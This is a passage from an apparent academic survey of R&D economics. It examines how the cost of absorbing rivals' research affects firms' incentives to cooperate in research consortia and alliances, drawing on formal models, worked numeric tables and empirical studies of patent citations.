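The case for the broad equilibrium is weaker if a firm can learn from a rival without being learned from. Suppose that in the same example half of firm 1's findings leak to firm 2, while firm 1 learns nothing. Firm 1 would earn about 533 and firm 2 would earn 2,000. Each firm would then prefer only to receive, whatever its rival did, so both would end up closed and earn 1,020 each. Wiethaus accepts this point and contrasts these models with one by Poyago-Theotoky, in which firms control only how much they give away and competitors therefore share nothing.

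Unequal firms face a similar problem even when knowledge flows both ways. In Wiethaus's model, a broader approach directly benefits a firm only if its rival does at least half as much research. A firm with three times its rival's budget would mostly be giving findings away. Wiethaus cites studies by von Hippel and Schrader of engineers who trade information with competitors' staff only when they expect something comparable in return. A consortium can make sharing more even by requiring every member to contribute, though a large member might still think it was giving more than it got.

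Wiethaus's main example of competitors choosing the same approach is the wiring inside chips, which Lim studied. IBM, Motorola, Intel, AMD and other major chip makers all adopted copper, although aluminium would also have been feasible. They also used the same process to deposit the copper, although several others were available. This fits the broad equilibrium, but it would also fit if copper was the best choice or if equipment suppliers supported only one process. Lim describes the benefit as connection to external sources of technical knowledge, which could include universities and suppliers as well as rivals.

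Bae objects to the order of the stages and finds it awkward to have firms choose their approach and budget separately, because both affect how much a firm can learn. The order does seem reasonable for some decisions. A chip maker cannot easily change the metal its factories use, but it can revise its research budget every year. Bae instead has firms divide a budget between their own research and research that helps them learn. The next section covers this kind of model.

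### What a research approach is in practice

Grünfeld suggests that the approach could stand for how much patent protection a firm seeks or how specific its innovations are to the firm. Patents fit the formula poorly and are closer to the one-way case, because a firm that patents its inventions can stop rivals from using them while still reading the rivals' patents and papers. The same is true of a firm that keeps its findings secret.

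The formula fits better when a choice affects incoming and outgoing knowledge together:

- **Tools.** If two laboratories use the same make of etching machine, a setting that works in one will probably work in the other.
- **Standards.** Firms that measure defects in the same way can use each other's test results without repeating the tests.
- **Problem definitions.** Two firms that both want to reduce the power a chip uses at a given speed can compare their progress directly, while a firm that has set itself a different target has to work out what their results mean for it.
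- **Technologies.** Gil Moltó and colleagues point out that firms can make therapeutic proteins in plant, insect or mammalian cells. A firm that works with insect cells should learn most from others that use them.

A consortium can settle many of these matters for its members, who should then need fewer people to interpret its results. A member that insists on its own tools and standards should need more people to do this.

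It is less clear that a consortium could bring δ down to zero. Wiethaus notes that Kamien and Zang use "broad" and "basic" research as synonyms. But Cohen and Levinthal expected firms to need more research of their own to learn from basic science. Bae also calls the link between broad and basic research ambiguous. If "broad" means basic, the claim that members can learn without doing research is hard to believe. It is more plausible if "broad" means shared tools and standards, although someone at each firm would still need to know how to use the tools.

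### How far apart partners should be

In Kamien and Zang's formula, firms with identical approaches learn the most from each other. But two such firms may both make the same discovery, and the formula would still count their research in full because it has no term for duplication. Barba Navaretti, Bussoli and colleagues (2000), in *Information Sharing, Research Co-ordination and Membership of Research Joint Ventures*, distinguish research paths that are substitutes from those that are complements. They find that firms are likely to gain more from cooperating when their paths are complementary, because a discovery is then more probable.

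Other models therefore look for the best distance between partners. Egbetokun and Savin (2014), in *Absorptive capacity and innovation*, describe a trade-off between understanding a partner and learning something new from it. In their follow-up model, Savin and Egbetokun (2013), in *Emergence of Innovation Networks from R&D Cooperation with Endogenous Absorptive Capacity*, use a formula for the fraction of a partner's knowledge that a firm absorbs, which simplifies to

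4(d/R)(1 − d/R).

Here d is the distance between what the two firms know, and R is the firm's reach, the distance beyond which it understands nothing. If R is 10, the firm absorbs 36% from a partner at distance 1 or 9, and everything from one at distance 5. It absorbs nothing from a partner whose knowledge is identical to its own.

A firm can extend its reach by spending on research meant for learning. With the values that Savin and Egbetokun use, a firm that spends 9 units on such research has four times the reach of one that spends nothing. This gives a firm a reason to keep a laboratory if its partners are far away. But the formula also implies that a better-prepared firm can learn less from a close partner, and it is hard to see why it should. If the firm above raised its reach from 10 to 18, it would absorb everything from the partner at distance 9, but only 21% from the partner at distance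 1.

Savin and Egbetokun simulated 100 firms that could choose a new partner in every period. Partners' knowledge becomes more alike as they learn from each other, so they eventually have little left to teach, and the partnership may end. If one of them later makes a new discovery, the two may cooperate again. Firms that invest more in creating their own knowledge are also more attractive partners.

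The simulation assumes that a moderate distance is best, so it cannot show that this is true. In *Optimal Cognitive Distance and Absorptive Capacity*, Nooteboom, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues tested the idea on firms in technology alliances and found that innovation first rose and then fell as distance increased. The benefit of distance was much larger in alliances that explored radically new technology than in those that exploited what the partners already had. However, firms choose their own allies, so those with distant partners may already have been better at learning.

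A consortium has many members, so no single knowledge distance describes it. Caminati (2016), in *Clustering of R&D collaboration in Cournot oligopoly*, finds that if firms can absorb ideas only from others with similar knowledge, they form clusters. If they can learn across larger gaps, all the firms that collaborate are linked to one another. An industry-wide consortium should therefore work best where learning across gaps is fairly easy. Distance may also depend on which firm is learning from which, as Caminati (2021) assumes in *Knowledge distance and R&D collaboration in Cournot oligopoly*. For example, a firm that has worked with both copper and aluminium could understand the research of a firm that knows only copper more easily than the copper firm could understand its research.

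A consortium can reduce the conflict between understanding and novelty if its members share tools and standards but work on different questions. They could then understand one another's results while still producing different ones. But if the members closed their laboratories and drew all their knowledge from the consortium, they would gradually end up knowing the same things and have less to teach one another. On this argument, a member needs in-house research to have something new to contribute, even if it could understand the consortium's findings without doing its own.

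## What the cost of learning does to the case for joint research

Spence proposed research joint ventures as a remedy for free-riding, which leads firms to do too little research. But if using a rival's findings takes work, free-riding is harder, and joint ventures have less of it to remedy. Leahy and Neary modelled this effect. Their general results cover any number of equal firms, competing on quantity or on price. They take the difficulty of absorption, δ, as given, whereas Kamien and Zang let firms choose it.

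### How costly absorption changes the value of research

For a worked example with two firms, Leahy and Neary use a formula from an early version of Kamien and Zang's paper. If a firm does x units of research and its rival does X, the firm can use

y = (1 − δ) · x^δ · X^(1 − δ)

units of the rival's research, and its unit cost falls by x + βy. When both firms do the same amount, y is (1 − δ)X, so at δ = 0.5 each can use half of what the other finds. A firm that does no research can use nothing, unless δ is zero.

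Suppose the firm does one more unit of research. Its cost falls by 1 directly. The firm can also use a little more of what its rival has found, which lowers its cost by a further βδ(1 − δ). The full return to its own research is therefore

1 + βδ(1 − δ).

If the rival does the extra unit instead, the firm's cost falls by only β(1 − δ)². The factor 1 − δ appears twice because the firm can use only part of the rival's research to begin with, and because each further unit adds less when the firm's own research stays the same. Dividing the gain from the rival's unit by the gain from the firm's own unit gives the effective spillover:

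β(1 − δ)² / [1 + βδ(1 − δ)].

If β = 1, so that everything leaks, and δ = 0.5, the return to own research is 1.25 and the gain from a unit of the rival's research is 0.25. The effective spillover is 0.2, which means that even with complete sharing, another dollar of the partner's research is worth only 20 cents of the firm's own. In the earlier SEMATECH calculation, a member could have closed its laboratory if shared research had been worth 36 cents on the dollar. Here it could not, even if shared research were worth more than that, because a firm without a laboratory also loses access to the shared research.

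Leahy and Neary show that costly absorption raises the return to in-house research and lowers the effective spillover, and that both effects hold well beyond this formula. As δ goes up, the effective spillover keeps falling, but the return to in-house research rises and then falls back, because a laboratory does not help a firm learn when learning is effortless or impossible.

A firm's research also benefits others less relative to what the firm itself gains. With β = 1 and effortless learning, a unit of research lowers both firms' costs by 1, so the firm that pays for it ignores half the benefit. At δ = 0.5, the same unit lowers its own cost by 1.25 and its rival's by 0.25, so the firm ignores only a sixth. Joint budgets are meant to account for this ignored benefit.

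### Where cooperation stops raising research

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms do more research jointly than separately when the spillover is above one half. The same threshold applies here, but to the effective spillover. With β = 1, the effective spillover equals one half when

3δ² − 5δ + 1 = 0,

which gives δ = (5 − √13)/6, or about 0.23. The table uses the demand and cost figures of the earlier two-firm example, with complete leakage whether or not the firms cooperate.

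| Difficulty δ | Return to own research | Effective spillover | Research per firm, chosen separately | Research per firm, chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14.3 | 40.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.74 | 21.4 | 35.3 |
| 0.23 | 1.18 | 0.50 | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 28.6 | 12.5 |

At δ = 0.5, cooperation cuts research almost in half instead of nearly tripling it. The partners still earn more by cooperating (1,481 each instead of 1,244), because they stop spending heavily to take customers from each other. Their customers lose because the firms reduce their costs less and produce less.

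The limit is lower when more firms take part. The same formula gives about 0.11 for five equal firms, down from 0.23, and about 0.05 for fourteen, the number that founded SEMATECH. With more firms, each has more of the others' research to learn from, so its own research is worth more by comparison. A large consortium is therefore less likely than a small one to raise its members' research, if learning is equally hard in both.

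Assuming complete leakage between firms that do not cooperate may understate the value of a consortium, since sharing is one of the things it adds. Leahy and Neary therefore also compare a venture that shares everything with separate firms whose findings leak only in part. Sharing improves the venture's results, but society always does better without the venture above some level of difficulty. In the two-firm example, if half of all findings leak without a venture, that level is about 0.59, and consumers start to lose at about 0.36. Between the two levels, the venture benefits society only because the firms save more on research than consumers lose.

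The results in the table leave out the saving from avoiding duplication, because this formula, like Kamien and Zang's published one, has no term for it. A government that wants to avoid duplication could accept these results and still favour a consortium. The results count against the other argument, that firms need a consortium to make them do enough research.

Leahy and Neary also assume that sharing raises β but does not change δ. A consortium whose members adopt common tools and standards might lower δ too, which would move the members up the table, towards the rows where cooperation raises research. Leahy and Neary do not estimate δ for any industry, so it is hard to say which row a real industry belongs in.

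### Publicly available knowledge

Leahy and Neary also include public knowledge, such as university findings, which a firm can use only if it does its own research. In-house research then has three benefits: it produces findings, helps the firm use its rivals' findings, and helps it use public ones.

Suppose, in the case with β = 1 and δ = 0.5, that another unit of research also lets the firm use public knowledge worth 0.75. The return to its own research rises from 1.25 to 2. A unit of the rival's research still lowers the firm's cost by 0.25, so the effective spillover falls from 0.2 to 0.125. Leahy and Neary prove that more public knowledge lowers the effective spillover whenever it does not make rivals' findings more useful and in-house research does not make a firm worse at using further public knowledge.

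Public research thus has a benefit beyond the knowledge itself, since firms worry less about helping their rivals when most of the reward for their own research comes from elsewhere. Leahy and Neary prefer public research to direct subsidies for firms, because the government does not have to pick winners and firms have less chance to capture the policy. They add that a full assessment would have to include the cost of the public research.

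The size of the effect depends on whether firms use public research in this way. Arora and colleagues found that the average listed American firm hardly responded to university publications, which suggests that the effect is small for most firms, at least for published knowledge.

The argument may apply better to a consortium's central laboratory. SEMATECH's dues depended on a member's sales, so the amount of shared research a member received did not depend on how much research it did in-house. In that respect, the consortium's findings were like public knowledge. If members needed to do their own research to use those findings, the central laboratory gave them a reason to keep their own laboratories, and perhaps to enlarge them.

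### Models with different assumptions

Grünfeld's threshold for cooperation is equivalent to the one in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, although the percentages differ. In Grünfeld's model, a firm absorbs the fraction ax/(1 + ax) of its rival's research, where x is the firm's own research and a measures how much that research helps it learn. Joint research exceeds separate research only if firms absorb more than about 62% of each other's findings, compared with 50% in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. When firms absorb 62%, another unit of research lowers a firm's own cost by 1.24 and its rival's by 0.62, so the effective spillover is again one half.

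The models differ on the effect of market size. In Leahy and Neary's formula, the fraction a firm absorbs depends on its research relative to its rival's, so if both firms double their research, neither absorbs a larger fraction. In Grünfeld's formula, the fraction depends on the absolute amount of research. Firms in a large market do a lot of research for their own purposes and can therefore absorb nearly everything, so free-riding becomes a problem again.

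Grünfeld measures market size by the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the initial unit cost. The parameter a is how much in-house research helps a firm learn from others. When a is 1, firms absorb about 56% of each other's research at a gap of 1 and 69% at a gap of 2, so cooperation would reduce research in the smaller market and raise it in the larger one. At a gap of 100, separate firms do 44 units of research each, compared with 80 if nothing leaked. Welfare is then highest when in-house research helps firms learn only a little. It is about 18,500 when a is 0.1 and 12,900 when a is 10.

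Cohen and Levinthal's account of learning gives some support to both the absolute and the relative formula. A firm's engineers know just as much chemistry after a rival hires more chemists, which favours the absolute measure. But the firm needs more people to follow a field when others are producing more findings in it, so there is also a case for the relative measure.

Kaiser (2000), in *Research Cooperation and Research Expenditures with Endogenous Absorptive Capacity*, uses the same formula for learning as Leahy and Neary's example but allows the two firms to sell different products. With complete leakage, cooperation raises research when δ is below about 0.23 if the products are perfect substitutes, and below about 0.44 if they are halfway between perfect substitutes and unrelated goods. If the products are unrelated, cooperation raises research at any δ below 1, because a firm loses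 no customers when its partner's costs fall. In *R&D with Spillovers and Endogenous Absorptive Capacity* (2002), Kaiser calls the degree of market competition a key determinant of how cooperation affects research.

The working paper also mistakenly states that cooperation always raises research when δ is high enough. The statement rests on an inequality that should have been reversed when it was divided by a negative number. With identical products and δ = 0.5, no amount of leakage satisfies the original condition.

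Kaiser infers that firms should cooperate more often with suppliers and customers than with competitors. In a 1995 survey of German service firms, those that cooperated spent somewhat more on innovation, though the difference was only weakly significant. The survey did not record how much firms spent on individual projects, so it cannot show whether the extra money went into using a partner's findings.

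In all these models, the same research both produces findings and helps a firm learn. Wiethaus separates the two. A firm spends one budget on innovation and another on absorbing or imitating its rival's innovations, and its unit cost falls by

u₁ + β · v₁^δ · u₂^(1 − δ),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two firms' innovation efforts and v₁ is firm 1's effort to absorb. Each kind of effort costs its square. The formula lacks the factor 1 − δ, so a given δ means easier learning here than in the table above.

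Cooperation raises innovation only when leakage, β, exceeds a threshold, which rises from 0.5 to roughly 0.8 when δ = 0.2. When δ = 0.5, cooperation does not raise innovation at any level of leakage. Even with complete leakage, partners at that δ put only 79% as much effort into innovation as competitors do, and 55% as much into absorption.

Cooperation reduces absorption in every case Wiethaus reports. A firm's innovation also helps its partner, but its absorption helps only itself and takes some customers from the partner, so partners agree to do less absorption. They also divide their money better, achieving any given cost reduction with the least possible spending. In the case with δ = 0.5 and complete leakage, competitors spend about 35% of their research budgets on absorption and partners about 21%. Within the model, the partners' 21% is a direct estimate of how much in-house research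 a consortium member keeps for the sake of learning.

Wiethaus bases the separate budgets for inventing and absorbing on studies of imitation, including one by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues that found imitation cost, on average, about 65% as much as the original innovation. This shows that imitators have costs of their own, but not that a team can absorb well without inventing anything, as the formula allows. If a team can do that, a consortium member could close most of its laboratory and keep a small group to follow the shared work. Otherwise, the single budget in the other models is the better description.

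### Free-riding among agents who do not compete

Denrell, Luukkonen and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for Absorptive Capacity Alleviates the Free-Rider Problem in Knowledge Production*, reach a more cheerful conclusion about costly learning. Their agents, who could be people or firms, divide their effort between learning for themselves and learning from others. An agent that spends a share s on its own learning receives

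ws + (1 − s) · f(s) · θS.

Here w is the payoff to working alone, S is the total effort the other agents put into their own learning, and θ is the rate at which an agent can learn from them. The agent absorbs a fraction f(s), which rises with its own learning.

If seven agents can absorb everything without effort, f is always 1, and with θ = 0.4 and w = 0.5, each spends 0.21 of its effort on its own learning. The other six then provide knowledge worth 0.4 × 6 × 0.21, or 0.50, which is what an agent would get by working alone. If the others did more, everybody would prefer to copy, and if they did less, everybody would prefer to work alone. Each agent therefore earns the same 0.50 as if nobody shared anything, a paradox that Denrell and colleagues trace to a 1988 paper by Rogers.

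Suppose the fraction an agent absorbs equals the share of effort it spends on its own learning, so that f(s) = s. Each agent then spends 0.66 of its effort on its own learning and earns 0.68. Absorbing everything the others know would be worth 1.58 per unit of effort. Each agent absorbs 66% of it, which is worth 1.04, twice the payoff to working alone. But an agent that moved more of its effort into copying would absorb a smaller fraction, so each agent keeps working on its own learning, which leaves more for everyone to learn.

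This result depends on agents having to choose between the two kinds of learning. Denrell and colleagues also analyse a version closer to Cohen and Levinthal's model, in which agents receive other people's knowledge without spending any time on it. The paradox then disappears, because agents who share end up with the same knowledge as agents who work alone, at a lower cost. It returns if learning from others also takes paid effort. Consortium members are probably somewhere in between, since they receive the reports automatically but their engineers have to spend time on them.

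The result also depends on every agent behaving alike. If one agent does all the work and the rest copy, a slight need for absorptive capacity may change nobody's behaviour. In an example from Denrell and colleagues, the only effect is that the copiers' payoff falls from 1 to 0.9. A consortium with one dominant laboratory and many passive members could be in this position.

The biggest difference from Leahy and Neary's model is that these agents do not compete in a market, so when one learns something, the others lose nothing. This assumption fits academic scientists, one of the cases Denrell and colleagues want to explain, better than it fits chip makers who sell to the same customers.

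Even so, the two papers agree on how costly learning affects cooperation. The next table adds what the seven agents would do if they chose their effort jointly.

| | Own learning, chosen separately | Payoff | Own learning, chosen jointly | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from others is effortless | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Agents absorb only in proportion to their own learning | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

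An agreement raises each agent's payoff by 0.38 when learning is effortless, but by only 0.03 when learning takes effort. In the second case, the agents already work because they need to learn, so an agreement adds little. Leahy and Neary's firms behave similarly, and their separate research rises from 14.3 units at δ = 0 to 40 units at δ = 0.5. Because those firms also compete, an agreement between them can even reduce research.

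The highest payoff in the table, 0.88, requires both effortless learning and an agreement. Total welfare in the two-firm example with complete leakage is also highest under these conditions, at about 11,200, compared with 8,200 when firms decide separately at δ = 0.5. Learning that takes effort is therefore useful mainly where firms cannot agree on how much research each will do, or cannot enforce the agreement. A consortium should try to make its findings as easy to use as possible if it can hold its members to their research budgets. If it cannot, easy access to the findings may encourage members to stop contributing.

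A membership rule might avoid this problem. Denrell and colleagues show that the agents would reach the 0.88 without any agreement on effort if spending 0.60 on their own learning let them absorb everything, and spending less let them absorb sufficiently less. A consortium could imitate this by giving its full results only to members that do enough research themselves. To enforce the rule, it would need to see what goes on in its members' laboratories, which firms that rely on secrecy are unlikely to allow.

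## The view that learning depends on the partner

Most of the models above give a firm a single difficulty of absorption, δ, for all its rivals' findings. In practice, a chip maker might learn easily from one member of a consortium and hardly at all from another. Lane and Lubatkin (1998), in *Relative Absorptive Capacity and Interorganizational Learning*, therefore proposed relative absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to learn from a particular partner. In this notation, a firm would have a separate δ for each partner, and two partners could have different values of δ for each other.

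Lane and Lubatkin objected that the usual definition of absorptive capacity implies that a firm can learn equally well from any organisation. The objection is a little unfair to Cohen and Levinthal, who held that people learn best what is close to what they already know. It applies better to the usual measure of absorptive capacity, research spending, because a firm's research budget is the same whoever its partner is.

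### What makes a partner easy to learn from

Lane and Lubatkin call the learning firm the "student" and the firm it learns from the "teacher". They name three conditions that help the student learn, one for each part of absorptive capacity.

The student firm needs to know the basic science behind the teacher firm's findings to recognise their value. A drug company whose chemists have never worked with antibodies would struggle to judge an antibody firm's results. However, the two firms' specialised knowledge should differ, or the student would have little to learn.

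A firm can assimilate its partner's findings more easily if the two firms have similar structures and pay their staff in similar ways. Pay affects what people work on and what they share. If one firm rewards scientists for publishing and the other pays bonuses for meeting deadlines, their staff may disagree about which results are worth discussing.

To apply the findings, the student firm should be familiar with the teacher firm's commercial problems. A company that sells pills to millions of people may not see how to make money from a treatment for a few hundred.

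Lane and Lubatkin tested these ideas on research alliances in which pharmaceutical companies were the students and biotechnology firms were the teachers. The students learned more when the partners had similar basic knowledge, belonged to similar research communities and had similar pay practices. They also learned more when the partners centralised research to a similar degree and ran lower management with similar formality. Together, these similarities explained more of the variation in learning than research spending did.

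The result weakens the case for keeping a large laboratory to build absorptive capacity, since a consortium member that doubled its research budget might learn little more. But it does not show that members could do without research. A firm gets much of its basic knowledge of a field from earlier research there, so what its laboratory studies may matter more than its size. A drug company could spend a billion dollars on heart disease research and still learn little from an antibody firm. Its total budget would then predict learning badly even if antibody research were essential.

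### Races to learn

A firm in an alliance may not want its partner to learn from it. The management scholar Gary Hamel studied nine international alliances for *Competition for Competence and Inter-Partner Learning within International Strategic Alliances* (1991). Some partners competed to learn the other's skills faster than they taught their own. How much a firm learned depended on whether it had set out to learn, how open its partner was, and how willing its own staff were to be taught. A firm that has learned what it wanted needs its partner less, so it can demand better terms or leave.

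*Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer* (Mowery, Oxley and Silverman, 1996) repeats one of Hamel's examples. An executive at an American industrial company said of a Japanese partner, "They learned the business from us, mastered our process technology", and complained that the partner now competed with the American company outside Japan. The alliance had lasted 20 years, so the American company also had plenty of time to learn from its partner.

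Some alliances give their members no reason to race to learn from each other. Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, distinguish private from common benefits. A firm earns private benefits by using its partner's skills in its own separate business, which it can do as soon as it has learned them. Common benefits come from the joint work and depend on both partners having learned. Competition is most severe when a firm's private benefits are large relative to its common ones. A firm with many businesses outside the alliance can use what it learns in more places, so it has a stronger reason to race.

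In an invented example, two firms form an alliance that costs each of them 3 a year. Each firm gains 20 in its own products from learning the other's skill, but nothing from learning half of it. If both stay until both have learned, each also receives a common benefit. Learning takes two years for a firm with a large laboratory and four for a firm with a small one.

Suppose firm A has a large laboratory, firm B has a small one, and the common benefit is 2. After two years, A can leave with 20 − 6 = 14. If it waited two more years for B, it would earn only 20 − 12 + 2 = 10, so it leaves. B has then paid 6, learned only half the skill, and gets nothing back. If the common benefit is 10, A earns 18 by waiting, so it stays. The table gives a firm's earnings in each case, before the cost of its laboratory.

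| Firm's own laboratory | Partner's laboratory | Common benefit of 2 | Common benefit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 10 | 18 |
| Large | Small | 14 | 18 |
| Small | Large | −6 | 18 |
| Large | Large | 16 | 24 |

If a large laboratory costs 8 more than a small one and the common benefit is 10, neither firm will pay for the large one. It adds nothing if the partner is slow, because the faster firm has to wait, and only 6 if the partner is fast, which is less than the extra cost.

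With a common benefit of 2, a large laboratory adds only 4 if the partner's is small. If the partner's is large, a firm with a small laboratory would lose 6 and would do better not to join. With a large laboratory, it would earn 16, or 8 after paying for the laboratory. Each firm therefore wants a large laboratory if it expects the other to have one. If both build one, each ends up with 8, although each would have had 10 if both had kept small ones.

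These firms keep laboratories in order to learn, as Cohen and Levinthal would expect, but they are paying to learn faster than their partner. Both firms could save money by agreeing to learn more slowly.

In *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, Inkpen (2000) finds some of Khanna and colleagues' concepts interesting but thinks their reliance on simple economic models leaves the framework somewhat disconnected from how firms manage alliances. The example above is open to the same criticism, because managers may not know when they have finished learning, and a firm known for leaving early might find it hard to attract another partner.

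A firm that fears losing the learning race can also share less of what it knows. In *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* (1998), Larsson, Bengtsson and colleagues argue that good partners invite exploitation, which reduces what the alliance learns as a whole. They classify firms by how receptive they are to a partner's knowledge and how transparent they are with their own. A competitive firm is highly receptive but not transparent. If both partners behave this way, neither has much to learn from the other, and a bigger in-house laboratory would not help.

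### Using a partner's knowledge without learning it

Grant and Baden-Fuller (2004), in *A Knowledge Accessing Theory of Strategic Alliances*, argue that the main advantage of an alliance is that a firm can use its partner's knowledge without acquiring it. They think it is usually a mistake to assume, as the idea of a learning race does, that partners want each other's skills. Each partner joins "with the intention of maintaining its distinctive base of specialized knowledge". Mowery and colleagues give the example of an alliance in which one firm designs an advanced chip and the other makes it, so the designer gets its chips without learning how to run a factory.

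Dividing fields between partners can save a lot of research. Suppose that keeping up with chip design and keeping up with manufacturing each cost a firm 10 a year. Two firms that each keep up with both fields spend 40 a year between them. If each keeps up with one field and relies on its partner for the other, they spend 20 plus the cost of coordinating their work. Grant and Baden-Fuller add that an alliance can make fuller use of knowledge that one firm can't fully use in its own products. They expect the advantages to be greater when firms are unsure what knowledge they will need in future, or when being first with a new product is profitable.

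On this view, a firm keeps its laboratory because the laboratory's work is the firm's contribution to the alliance. The firm should do less research in its partner's field and at least as much in its own. The acquiring view implies that the firm should do more research in its partner's field, because it would need staff who can learn what the partner knows.

Accessing a partner's skills without learning them also removes the reason to leave early, because the firm cannot take those skills with it. But the firm then depends on its partner, and if the partner leaves, the firm may be unable to return to a field it stopped researching years before.

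Some firms seem to want access to a partner's skills, while others want to acquire them. In *Knowledge Search in International Cooperative Ventures*, Shenkar and Li examined 90 firms in China that were looking for partners. These firms looked for new knowledge only where they already had complementary knowledge, which suits an alliance between specialists. But those that wanted a partner's tacit knowledge preferred a jointly owned company, and presumably hoped to learn something they could keep.

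### Do partners grow more alike?

Partners' technologies should become more similar if the firms acquire each other's knowledge, but remain different or grow further apart if they only use it, as each specialises. Mowery and colleagues tested this with patents, which list the earlier patents they build on. For each firm in an alliance, they calculated the cross-citation rate, the share of its patent citations that went to its partner's patents.

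They studied 792 two-firm alliances formed in 1985 and 1986, each with at least one American partner. For each alliance, they compared citation rates from before 1985 with rates from after 1986, and they did the same for 858 random pairs of firms that had no alliance with each other.

On average, the allied firms did not grow more alike than the other pairs did. Their citation rates changed more, but some rose and others fell. Before an alliance, the two partners' rates added up to 0.57% on average, and the total then rose or fell by an average of 0.77 percentage points. The partners became more alike in 191 alliances, about a quarter of the sample. Mowery and colleagues conclude that some alliances transfer knowledge while others let firms specialise.

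The comparison with random pairs probably exaggerates the effect of alliances. Mowery and colleagues found that firms tend to choose partners whose patents they already cite. Two firms picked at random are likely to have few citations to each other in either period, so their rates have little room to fall. Allied firms' rates could move further in both directions by chance. For example, one pair's combined rate fell from 50% to zero, which could easily happen if a firm's patents contained only a few citations.

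It is also unclear whether partners have specialised when their expertise diverges, because firms that moved into different work after a failed alliance would show the same pattern as a designer and a manufacturer that worked together successfully. Convergence is ambiguous too, since two firms developing a product together may cite each other's patents even if neither could do the other's work. A better test of whether a firm has acquired a skill would be to see if it can do that work alone after the alliance ends.

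How much a firm learns from a partner may also depend on the type of contract. Al-Laham, Amburgey and Baden-Fuller (2010), in *Who is My Partner and How Do We Dance?*, treat biotechnology licences as a way to access knowledge and joint research as a way to learn, because only joint research requires the partners' staff to work together. They acknowledge that other studies found firms sharing a good deal of knowledge under licences. In the patent data, jointly owned companies transferred more knowledge than contract-based alliances, and one-way contracts such as licences transferred less than two-way ones.

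Mowery and colleagues also asked which firms learned most in the 191 alliances where partners became more alike. Firms that had cited their partner's patents more often before the alliance increased those citations by more. Research spending as a share of sales made no significant difference, and larger firms learned less from their partners. These findings agree with Lane and Lubatkin's result, although the two studies measured learning quite differently. But the test leaves out alliances whose partners became less alike, and some of those may have involved similar firms that learned nothing from each other. The results for research spending and size also come from only 155 observations, because many firms were foreign or privately owned and had no usable figures.

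The same data give little support to the fear that Japanese firms were winning a race to learn from their partners. They learned slightly less from American partners than other foreign firms did, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Schildt, Keil and Maula (2012), in *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning*, tracked patent citations over the life of alliances and found that learning first rose and then fell. A firm that joined only for private benefits would have less and less reason to stay as learning declined. The citations cannot show whether learning slowed because firms had learned what they wanted or because their partners had become more guarded.

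### From two partners to many

These patent results come from alliances between two firms that had chosen each other. A firm that joins a consortium has to accept the other members, including some it would never have picked. If similar firms tend to choose each other, the average pair of consortium members will find it harder to learn from each other than the average pair of allies.

SEMATECH's 14 members formed 91 possible pairs, and a member learning directly from all the others would have had to understand 13 different companies. With a central laboratory, each member mainly needs to learn from the laboratory, and the consortium can try to make the laboratory easy to learn from. On Lane and Lubatkin's account, staff on loan from members should help, which would fit MCC's apparent trouble with staff hired from outside. But no laboratory could match the structure and pay of 14 different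 companies, so learning from it would probably still be easier for some members than for others.

A race to learn does less damage in a large consortium than in a two-partner alliance, which ends when either partner leaves. If one of 14 equal members leaves a consortium, the others can keep the programme going by paying about 8% more each, so the slower learners can finish learning. The member that left also gives up all later results.

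Members can still compete with each other while staying in the consortium. If all of them receive a report on the same day, the one with the best-prepared engineers will use it first and gain a lead. Khanna's *The Scope of Alliances* defines private benefits as those that go to only some participants, and such a lead fits that definition. A member would then have reason to keep a laboratory about as good as its rivals', even if all of them could safely shrink their laboratories together. This resembles the case in the example where each partner builds a large laboratory because it expects the other to have one.

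Holding back is probably easier in a large group. A consortium can check that a member has paid its dues, but it can hardly tell whether the member has lent its best engineers. A member that sends weaker engineers still receives everything the other 13 members contribute.

The specialisation that Grant and Baden-Fuller describe is harder when all the members make the same product. A chip designer can leave manufacturing to its partner, but SEMATECH's members each had to apply new production methods in their own factories. They could avoid some of that work when a finding came built into a machine. Specialisation should be easier in a consortium of suppliers, equipment makers and chip makers, and such firms may also share more knowledge. Mowery and colleagues found that, among alliances whose partners grew more alike, partners in the same industry transferred less knowledge than partners in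 different industries.

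## The view that absorptive capacity explains less than it seems to

Lane and Lubatkin found that research budgets poorly predicted which firms learned from their partners. Some management scholars have responded by redefining absorptive capacity to cover more than research. Others argue that most studies never tested the idea properly, because they measured absorptive capacity by research spending. A laboratory may also be worth its cost for reasons unrelated to learning. A consortium member would then keep one even if the shared findings took no effort to absorb.

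### Understanding a finding and using it

Zahra and George (2002) divided the concept into two parts in *Absorptive Capacity: A Review, Reconceptualization, and Extension*. Potential absorptive capacity is the ability to acquire and assimilate outside knowledge. Realized absorptive capacity is the ability to transform that knowledge, by combining it with what the firm already knows, and to exploit it in operations.

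Suppose a consortium issues 20 useful findings a year. Firm A sends good engineers to every briefing and understands 16 of the findings, but it uses 2 because its plant managers rarely interrupt production to try anything new. Firm B understands 4 and uses 3. If A hired enough researchers to understand all 20, it would use 2.5 at its present rate, whereas it would use 12 if it applied the findings it already understands at B's rate. Hiring more researchers would help B much more than A, because B uses three quarters of the findings it understands and A uses one eighth.

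Jansen, van den Bosch and Volberda (2005), in *Managing Potential and Realized Absorptive Capacity*, describe the risks of being strong in only one part of absorptive capacity. A firm that is good at acquiring knowledge but poor at using it pays to gather knowledge and may earn little from it. A firm with the opposite strengths can do well for a while and then be unable to respond when its environment changes.

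Their data came from 462 units of a financial services firm. Potential capacity was higher mainly where staff rotated between jobs, worked with other departments and took part in higher-level decisions. Realized capacity depended more on close contact among employees and on how units introduced newcomers to their way of working. These are all management practices, and the units presumably had no laboratories. Firms can therefore differ in absorptive capacity for reasons unrelated to research. The result may not hold for more technical knowledge, though, since a new way of handling loans is probably easier to learn than a new way of etching chips.

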